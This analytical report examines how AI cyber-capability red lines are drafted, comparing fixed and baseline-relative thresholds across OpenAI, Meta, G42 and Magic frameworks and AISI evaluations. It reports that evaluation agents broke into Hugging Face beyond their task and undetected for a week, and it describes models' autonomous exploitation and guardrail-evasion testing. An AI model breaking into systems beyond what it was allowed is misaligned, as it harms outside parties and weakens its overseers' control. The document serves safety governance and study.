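# Absolute and relative-uplift thresholds for AI cyber capability red lines

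## What a cyber capability threshold does and what it can be measured against

A red line on AI cyber capability is a limit that an AI system must not cross, or may cross only under stated safeguards. A treaty, a national law or a developer's own policy can set one. The rationale is that some systems may become so good at breaking into computers that nobody should build or release them without special precautions. Applying a red line is harder than stating it. If a rule forbids AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, a regulator must decide whether a particular system can. Almost any modern language model can draft a phishing email or explain a well-known software flaw, but the people who wrote the rule presumably did not mean to forbid all such models. The threshold is the level of capability at which the regulator's answer changes from no to yes.

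### What the public proposals say

The best-known proposals leave that point open. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at its Beijing session in 2024. Its cyber clause rules out any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". To apply the clause, an inspector would have to decide how large a loss is serious, whose network the attack must succeed against, how many successes in how many attempts make a system "able", and how much computing budget to give it for those attempts. The signatories called for methods to make the red lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, and they put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their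 systems would not. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice session later that year, would have developers show this to their domestic authorities. Neither statement specifies what would count as proof.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups (the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society) launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The call itself does not mention cyberattacks. An example does appear among the questions and answers on the campaign's website, which carries the call under its French title, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and it lists what this should cover at minimum:

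- AI-assisted mass social engineering (tricking people into handing over their passwords) that novices could carry out;
- autonomous attacks, from first step to last, on hardened critical infrastructure;
- discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

This is much more specific than the Beijing clause, but it still includes no test, and the campaign says it does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Scientists and diplomats are to work out the definitions together. Participants at a related round table made similar progress. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists offensive cyber capability among seven domains for red lines, but states that the specific lines it records lack full consensus.

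The proposals also forbid different things. The Beijing clause covers an ability, the campaign's example covers a release, and the World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines on behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems. A court can judge an act after it has happened, but whoever enforces a rule about ability has to measure that ability beforehand, on a system that may never have attacked anyone. Such a rule therefore depends heavily on the threshold and the test.

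Governments are now closer to needing an answer. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails for AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his aim of a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The Straits Times also carried Reuters' account of the speech, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A day later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published results in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-defended company network without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports both the results and Burnham's call. AISI had shown Burnham the findings before he spoke, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni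 yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

Burnham relied mainly on a letter in which the institute warned about AI that improves itself without human involvement, so his call can't be attributed to the cyber results alone. None of his four guardrails contains a cyber threshold, but one is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, which they can only do against a standard. Scientists had already pressed the same point and given a timeframe. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected non-state actors with minimal technical capacity to gain certain state-level attack capabilities within a year.

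### What there is to measure

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, and a threshold can refer to either. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare a repair. Once the vendor publishes a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against any organisation that has not installed the patch. This is why it matters whether AI can help attackers develop exploits faster than organisations install patches.

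A single exploit rarely gets attackers what they want, so an intrusion usually runs through several stages, which security practitioners call a kill chain. The first is reconnaissance, which the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *AI in Cyber* describes as gathering information to choose targets and plan. The attackers then gain a foothold on a machine, acquire the rights of a more powerful user, and move from machine to machine until they reach the data or controls they came for.

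The chain matters for thresholds because skill at one stage does not reliably produce a completed intrusion. In a simplified intrusion with five independent stages and one try at each, a system that passes each stage 90% of the time completes the intrusion about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A system that passes each stage half the time completes it about 3% of the time. Real attackers can often retry, which improves their odds, though a noisy failure may also alert the defenders and end the attempt. With or without retries, a threshold for finding vulnerabilities and one for completing an intrusion can be reached years apart.

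The difficulty of each stage depends on the target. A *hardened target* is a patched, well-configured system behind current security controls. Most organisations' systems are less well defended, and an AI system that can break into a neglected office network may make no progress against a hardened target.

Testers use two main kinds of exercise. In a *capture-the-flag exercise* (CTF), the system solves a self-contained hacking puzzle by recovering a hidden string of text, the flag. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps together to reach a goal. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article summarising a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urges governments to put more weight on realistic multi-stage scenarios and less on idealised CTFs.

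Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the range behind the December results, as a simulated research company with three separate Windows login domains (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no account on those domains. It wins if it recovers the scrambled form of the research domain's main administrator password. The builders planted no route to that password, unlike in the AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, which the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a small, weakly defended network.

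### Triggering scrutiny and deciding on release

People use "threshold" for two different decisions, and confusing the two leads to mistakes in arguments about red lines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. A model that crosses it gets closer assessment and stronger protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether that model may be deployed or trained further with its safeguards in place. Shorter names for the two are *trigger threshold* and *acceptability threshold*.

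A model that can break into a hardened network when testers switch off its safeguards has crossed any reasonable trigger threshold. Whether its developer may sell access to it depends on how well its refusals hold up against a determined user, who gets an account, and how hard the model would be to steal. These conditions change with the form of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch users and cut them off, but it can do neither if it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The same capability might therefore be acceptable in the hosted version and unacceptable in the downloadable one. AISI ran its December tests with the safeguards disabled, so the results help show whether a model has crossed a trigger threshold but provide very little evidence about whether releasing it is acceptable.

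The two thresholds also differ in the consequences of a mistake. If a trigger threshold is reached too early, the developer carries out an assessment it did not need. A wrong acceptability threshold can keep a harmless product off the market or allow the release of a dangerous one. It seems reasonable to let a trigger be early and fairly crude, but to require much better evidence before a law bans something.

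The Beijing clause is hard to place in this scheme. Read literally, it forbids the ability itself, whatever safeguards are in place. But it applies to AI *systems*, and a developer could argue that a dangerous model with reliable filters is a system that cannot attack anyone. That reading would allow far more models. The campaign's example is plainly an acceptability threshold, because it covers only what is "uncontrolled" and would permit a release under control.

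Both kinds of threshold need a quantity to measure, and capability is only one candidate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options. The computing power used in training is easy to count, but it is a poor indicator of danger because better algorithms let smaller models do more. A threshold could instead limit risk directly, as the probability of harm combined with its size. Aviation regulators do this with failure rates per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data and well-understood failure modes, which AI lacks. Some developers start from outcomes they want to prevent and ask whether a model could uniquely enable them. Most use capability, which is more closely related to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. The paper lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

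### A level or a margin, and over what

An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of capability, such as automated compromise of a hardened network, set without reference to what others can do. A *relative-uplift threshold* is a margin over a *baseline*. *Uplift* is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or cost from having the AI system in addition to that baseline. IDAIS used both forms in one document. Its cyber clause sets a fixed level. Its weapons clause sets a margin by saying that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't specify the baseline for measuring that increase.

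The baseline can be a human team, tools that contain no AI, or the AI tools that attackers can already get. Whoever writes the rule must also choose between a *fixed-year baseline*, which stays at a stated date, such as the tools available in 2023, and a *moving baseline*, which uses what is available on the day of the assessment. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models.

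The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose that finding an exploitable flaw in some product cost $10,000 with the tools of 2023, and that the red line is a tenfold cut in this cost. Suppose also that by 2026 widely available AI tools have brought the cost down to $2,000. With a fixed-year baseline the line sits at $1,000. With a moving baseline it now sits at $200. A new system that finds the flaw for $500 offers a twentyfold cut against 2023 and a fourfold cut against 2026, so it breaks the fixed-year rule and complies with the moving one. (These figures are invented, but nothing in the argument depends on their size.)

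A relative threshold with a fixed baseline works like an absolute one, except that someone has to establish years later what the old tools could do. In the example, a tenfold cost reduction from 2023 tools is a fixed level of $1,000 written as a ratio. The more important choice is whether the baseline moves, and both options have known drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard can handicap careful developers while less careful ones go ahead. A moving baseline permits *risk creep*, the growth in total risk through many releases that each add too little to cross the line.

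Thresholds that compare AI with people can also be fixed or moving. "As good as a 2024 team without AI" is fixed because nothing that happens after 2024 can change what such a team could do, while "better than today's teams" moves, and moves quickly if those teams use AI. The word "currently" can make a threshold ambiguous. Just Security describes a class of highly autonomous agents that could carry out operations which "currently require" roughly tens of experienced hackers over several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. If "currently" means the date of writing, the threshold is fixed. If a regulator reinterprets it every year, the threshold rises as hackers become more capable, and an operation no longer qualifies once a team of three with good software can carry it out.

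| Wording of the threshold | Bar | Baseline | Does the bar move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises a stated hardened network unaided | Level | None | No |
| Cuts the cost of finding a flaw tenfold against 2023 tools | Margin | Tools, fixed year | No |
| Cuts that cost tenfold against tools now available | Margin | Tools, moving | Yes |
| Matches a 2024 team without AI | Comparison with people | Human team, fixed year | No |
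| Outperforms today's teams | Comparison with people | Human team, moving | Yes |

Real drafting is less tidy than the table. The campaign's line about outpacing patching compares the attacker with defenders, so it moves whenever defenders patch faster. An absolute level can also shift if the meaning of its terms changes. "Hardened" means protected by current controls, which change over time. Zero Energy ran on patches from before September 2026, and that will look careless in a few years. To keep the level fixed, a drafter has to write the patch date and the list of controls into the rule, and accept that the rule will eventually describe a network nobody would call hardened.

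## Fixed capability bars

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special protection, sets two absolute cyber thresholds. OpenAI's models have now reached both, so there is a record of how a fixed bar works in practice. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Both are trigger thresholds, so OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough for a release.

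### The wording, clause by clause

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is whatever stops attackers from running more attacks at once, such as a shortage of skilled people. A model can remove one by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which presumably means flaws that are useful in a real attack. The first is much harder. The second has no condition about defences and doesn't require zero-days, so a model that could find known flaws on unpatched machines and exploit them at scale would arguably qualify.

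Critical also has two routes. On the zero-day route, a model with tools must find unknown flaws and write working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help. On the attack route, it must devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI does not define "novel", but its examples are new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control, the channel through which attackers direct the machines they have compromised. Read literally, "of all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed the trivial ones, which can't be what OpenAI meant.

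G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, uses much broader wording. G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies from AI developers. In the summary on its website, G42 describes the cyber capability that calls for stronger safeguards as "enabling automated cyberattacks". Taken on its own, that phrase would cover a model that could help a programmer write something like the Morris worm, which spread from computer to computer in 1988 with nobody directing it. The phrase works better as a prompt for further evaluation than as a legal test. G42 also attaches a graduated response to its thresholds, with four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security.

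| Element | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical, zero-day route | OpenAI: Critical, attack route | G42's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Automate complete operations, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find zero-days and write working exploits | Devise and carry out a novel attack | Enable automated attacks |
| Target | "Reasonably hardened" for operations, unstated for flaws | Hardened, real-world, critical | Hardened | Unstated |
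| Number of targets | Unstated | "Many" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Human role | Unstated beyond "automating" | None | Supplies the goal | Unstated beyond "automated" |
| Success rate | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Computing budget | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The last two rows matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a model produces a working exploit for some product in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $200. A tester who pays for one attempt will most likely see it fail. A tester who pays for fifty spends $10,000 and, if the attempts are independent, sees at least one success 92% of the time. Both have tested the same model, and they would give opposite answers to the question of whether it "can" do the task. An attacker is in the position of the second tester, since one working exploit is enough and running it shows whether it works. (The figures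 are invented.)

OpenAI fills part of this gap with its rules for testing. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a bar, but the framework does not include the scores. An outsider with the framework and a model therefore couldn't work out whether OpenAI would judge that the model had crossed a bar.

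OpenAI has also described High inconsistently. In December 2025 it said High meant models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The zero-day criterion is stricter than the framework's vulnerability criterion, which requires neither zero-days nor well-defended targets. The assistance criterion is looser than the framework, because a model can assist an intrusion without automating it. A model could therefore meet one description of High but not the other.

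The official wording has been more stable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists members' thresholds as of January 2026, with High and Critical as they stood in April 2025. OpenAI used the same test for Critical in August and September 2026. But in May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restated both bars for Californian and European regulators. Its equivalent of High, called Tier 2, covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the same bottlenecks. This makes a fixed bar partly relative, and OpenAI doesn't specify the baseline. The equivalent of Critical is almost unchanged. The new document doesn't replace the old one, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach. G42's summary is undated and doesn't show whether G42's threshold has changed.

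### From High to Critical in seven months

On 10 December 2025, before any of its models had reached the High bar, OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI cited a rise in scores on a capture-the-flag exercise from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Chief executive Sam Altman later announced that an update to the company's coding model would be the first to reach High, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

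OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, as High as a precaution. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer has to show that a model is below the bar, much as the scientists at the Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had asked.

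Six months later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. Its most capable earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been only High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

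On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and used two zero-days it had found during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

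This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't fully match the Critical wording. The ExploitBench score covers known flaws, while the zero-day route concerns unknown ones. The browser and the operating system are only two hardened products, and the wording requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI gave no success rate for the expert-led tests and did not say how many other products Astra had failed to break. It also paraphrased the bar as finding flaws "without a person guiding each step", which allows more human help than the original "without human intervention". The verdict may well be right, and wrongly declaring a model dangerous is safer than wrongly clearing it. But OpenAI reached the verdict by weighing the evidence as a whole, and a sceptical court could reject it on the published results.

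The people who weighed the test results work for OpenAI. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI named no outside evaluator for the capability finding in its September announcement, although it had said in August that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing. The results from the AI Security Institute's hardened range came three months after that announcement.

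At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of it. It delayed some of Astra's training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work. So the bar prompted OpenAI to respond, but OpenAI was still deciding what response the bar required.

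In its 1 September announcement, the company also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a release. It planned to release the model soon, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers would get those functions first, and wider access for defensive work would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, leaving other filters and monitoring to stop it. The definition of Critical does not establish whether that rate is acceptable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made a related criticism of the 2025 text, which rarely specifies how much assurance safeguards must provide.

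### What a fixed bar does well and badly

The main advantage of a fixed bar is that people can prepare for it. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, more than two years before it treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so it had time to build filters and plan restricted access before its models were capable enough to need them. A regulator could likewise arrange inspectors and test facilities in advance.

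A fixed bar also does not change when a competitor releases a model. If another company had published an equally capable model in August, Astra would still have been Critical in September. (The framework separately allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, but that does not change the classification.) A fixed bar is also simpler to apply than a relative threshold, which requires the tester to measure the baseline as well as the new model, and the baseline measurement has its own uncertainty.

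The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the level in advance and can easily get it wrong. The Hugging Face incident suggests that OpenAI set Critical too high for at least one purpose. Agents running a cyber evaluation for OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know until a week afterwards. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use, and full safeguards during development begin at Critical. A model below Critical therefore took part in the kind of accident that those full safeguards are supposed to prevent. The evidence is less clear because a second, unnamed model also played a key role.

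Critical may also be too high because both ways of meeting it require hardened targets, and many hospitals and town councils run systems that aren't hardened. A model that could break into thousands of these systems without help could do enormous damage, yet it might not meet the definition. It would probably count as High, but so does every recent flagship model from OpenAI, so that threshold may be too low.

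Every new model will eventually exceed a bar that is low enough to give early warning. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model would reach High. Once all new models are High, the label no longer helps decide which ones deserve more attention. Critical may become uninformative too. The first model was declared Critical about seven months after the first was treated as High, and the framework has no higher level. If Astra's successors are also Critical, the label will not distinguish a slightly better model from one that is ten times as dangerous. A law with a single fixed line would have the same problem, and it could also end up prohibiting every new model.

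Some of those models will be for defenders. Companies want security audits to find unknown flaws in critical systems, and a fixed capability bar applies to that ability regardless of who uses it. OpenAI responded by restricting access, even though it wanted to help defenders. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate defensive work and even tasks unrelated to security.

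### Whether the bars are fixed at all

The High and Critical thresholds can shift even if their wording stays the same, because some terms, especially "hardened", depend on defences that improve. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. "Critical systems" also change as operators replace old equipment and connect new equipment. If those systems become harder to attack, a model needs more skill to meet the same definition.

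In an invented example, the test set is 20 hardened products and "many" means at least ten. In 2026 a model finds and exploits zero-days in 12 of them, so it is Critical. The vendors then run similar models on their own code and fix the flaws they find. By 2028 a much stronger model exists, and testers try both models on the old and new versions of the products.

| Versions tested | 2026 model succeeds on | 2028 model succeeds on |
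|---|---|---|
| As they were in 2026 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| As they are in 2028 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Both models are Critical if "hardened" means hardened by 2026 standards. If it means hardened by the standards at the time of assessment, the unchanged 2026 model stops being Critical, and the stronger 2028 model never becomes Critical. A regulator who hasn't defined the term could defend either classification.

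A bar that rises with the best defences is a poor guide to the danger facing organisations that still run older software, as many will. For a hospital still running the 2026 software, the 2028 model is by far the more dangerous of the two. The argument for raising the bar applies to organisations that use the new versions. If vendors have repaired most of the flaws that a model can find, the model is less dangerous to those organisations, and restricting it would mostly inconvenience defenders.

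Other terms in these definitions also shift over time. Better AI auditing shrinks the supply of zero-days even when attackers' models stay the same. A "novel" strategy becomes routine once others have copied it. The word "existing" in High's reference to bottlenecks creates the same problem. If one model has already removed the shortage of skilled attackers, a later model with identical abilities can't remove it again. OpenAI surely wouldn't read its policy that way, but a company fighting a ban in court might.

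A drafter can respond by dating the standard, as OpenAI does elsewhere in the same framework. Its High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for AI research uses researchers' 2024 baseline. Neither of its cyber thresholds has a date. A dated version might cover any model that takes over a network in at least five of ten attempts, each costing no more than $10,000, when the network is patched as of 1 September 2026 and has a stated list of security controls. Two laboratories should mostly agree about whether a model has reached that level, even if they disagree about whether it is the right one.

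Dating the standard means that the network will eventually look antiquated, and it also exposes the test to contamination. Vendors publish descriptions of the flaws they repair, so the training data of a 2028 model will cover many of the flaws in 2026 software, and the model could pass the test by recall. OpenAI built its second set of V8 flaws because of this contamination. Replacing old flaws with recent ones solved the problem but gave up the fixed date. A drafter could instead specify the controls and leave out the date, but would need to avoid terms whose meaning changes over time. Meta, whose thresholds describe outcomes, gives "fully patched" as an example of good protection, and that standard changes with every patch. The Frontier Model Forum also found limited consensus on best practice in security, so drafters would need to negotiate the list of controls.

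The most workable arrangement is probably a private set of test systems that engineers build to a published specification and replace as their flaws become known. The specification would keep the difficulty roughly constant, and replacing the systems would keep the answers out of the training data. Someone would still have to check that each replacement was as hard to break into as its predecessor, for instance by testing the same older models on both.

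## Thresholds set against skilled human teams

A drafter can describe a task's difficulty by how skilled people perform on it instead of listing patches and security controls. A threshold such as "finds flaws that would take an expert team a month" is easier to understand than a list of browser versions. The comparison is also relevant to risk because skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, which limits the number of serious attacks. A system that can do their work weakens that limit.

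To measure this, testers choose a group of people, give them a task under stated conditions, and record how many succeed, how long they take and what their time costs. They then give the model the same task and compare its results with theirs. The comparison depends heavily on who the people are and what help they may use, and the best-known thresholds of this kind specify neither.

### Meta's month of expert work

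The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) lists threat scenarios, which describe attacks that Meta tests its models against. In one, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in widely used software that "human expert teams" would need at least a month, on average, to find. The model must also do this for significantly less than the black-market price of such services "and/or" in a short time.

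Meta specifies a month in this threshold but not the size of the team. Two people working for a month put in about 320 hours, and ten people put in 1,600. The month is also hypothetical when a model finds a previously unknown flaw, because no team has been timed looking for it. Testers could ask experts for an estimate, or time several teams as they search software for a flaw that only the testers know about. They can't use the flaw's age, because a flaw can survive for ten years if nobody looks for it.

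The black-market price is a baseline that can change. If sellers use AI and cut their prices, a new model has to cost even less to use before it counts as dangerous. Sellers also charge for secrecy and the risk of prison, so the price reflects more than labour.

Meta replaced this text on 8 April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the month but compares cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This is an improvement, because sellers who adopt frontier AI no longer raise the bar. But nobody can now observe a world without frontier AI, so someone has to estimate what attacks would cost in it. The baseline may also still move. The 2025 version used "frontier" for the most advanced models, and on that reading last year's models gradually become part of the ordinary tools. (Meta's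 separate "net new" test, which decides what outcomes the framework covers, avoids this by excluding all general-purpose AI.)

The new version also covers weaker targets. The vulnerability scenario now requires only that the software be popular, whereas the 2025 version required best-practice protections. The separate break-in scenario now requires security typical for the kind of organisation under attack, rather than a fully patched corporate network. However, Meta added a requirement that the result be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

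Neither version quantifies "significantly less". Meta explained in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, and left the final assessment to senior managers. Under the 2026 version, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. This version appears to be in force, and Meta used it to approve a model in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

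### Magic's tenfold cut

Magic, which develops AI for writing software, set a numerical cyber threshold in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy, as summarised in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if its help cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. Under another clause, the model should not give a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure to a malicious actor who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

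The tenfold cut is a relative threshold, and the summary gives no date for the expert's original costs. To meet it, a model must remove 90% of the total cost of an attack, which is much harder for some kinds of attack than for others. Suppose an attack on a power grid costs $1 million, of which $800,000 pays for skilled hacking and $200,000 for industrial equipment to rehearse on. A model that did all the hacking for free would cut the cost only fivefold. The same model might easily pass the tenfold mark for finding a zero-day in a browser, because nearly all of that cost is labour.

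The undergraduate clause is closer to an absolute threshold, since it specifies the person, the time and the budget. But $1 million will buy more computing in 2028 than it did in 2024, so a model could cross the threshold without changing.

It isn't clear whether Magic still applies the policy. Jackson and colleagues listed version 1.0 in January 2026, and it is also on METR's list of developers' policies, but a policy can stay on such lists long after a company stops using it.

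| Part of the threshold | Kind | What can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: a month of expert-team work | Comparison with people, undated | Size of the team, AI help for the team |
| Meta, 2025: well below the black-market price | Margin, moving | Sellers' own use of AI |
| Meta, 2026: well below the cost without frontier AI | Margin, partly fixed | Better non-AI tools, the meaning of "frontier" |
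| Magic: tenfold cut in an expert's cost | Margin, undated | The expert's existing tools, which costs count |
| Magic: undergraduate skills, three months, $1 million | Level | The price of computing |

### Measuring in human hours

The *time horizon* is the most developed attempt to compare models with skilled humans. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Testers assemble tasks of very different lengths and find out how long experts need for each one. They run the model on all the tasks, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Because the horizon is always in human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

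AISI applies this method to its "narrow" cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on each task.

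In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The two estimates give very different timelines for reaching a threshold like Meta's. One expert's working month is about 160 hours, or 600 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, which is a little over nine doublings. Those would take about six years at the 8-month rate, and three years and seven months at the 4.7-month rate. If Meta's "team" means four people, the month is 640 hours, which adds two doublings. These are extrapolations far beyond the data, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction. They mainly show that a legislator who relied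 on the November estimate would have expected to have years longer to prepare than one who relied on February's.

The test is also too easy for the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A horizon can't be calculated if the model hardly ever fails, because there is no reliable point where the fitted curve crosses 80%. The token limit keeps success rates low enough to calculate a horizon and keeps models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. A threshold in human hours therefore needs a stated computing budget, as OpenAI's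 fixed bars do.

A second group, Lyptus Research, found a similar but slower acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus tested tasks with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the models, tasks and success rates differ.

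### Agents and professionals on the same network

Time horizons compare models with people indirectly, through a collection of exercises. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares them directly on the same live target. Ten penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the flaws, attacked a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each tester received a student-level account and $2,000, and could do up to ten hours of active work. Several AI agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, received the same kind of access. ARTEMIS is a scaffold the researchers built to divide the work among many copies of a model. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

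Each flaw earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The best human scored 111.4. The stronger version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second with 95.2 and nine valid findings. The weaker version ran on GPT-5 alone and scored 53.2, ahead of half the professionals but below their median of 59. GPT-5 scored 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 19.4 in CyAgent, so changing only the scaffold could move the same model from the middle of the human range to below every human participant.

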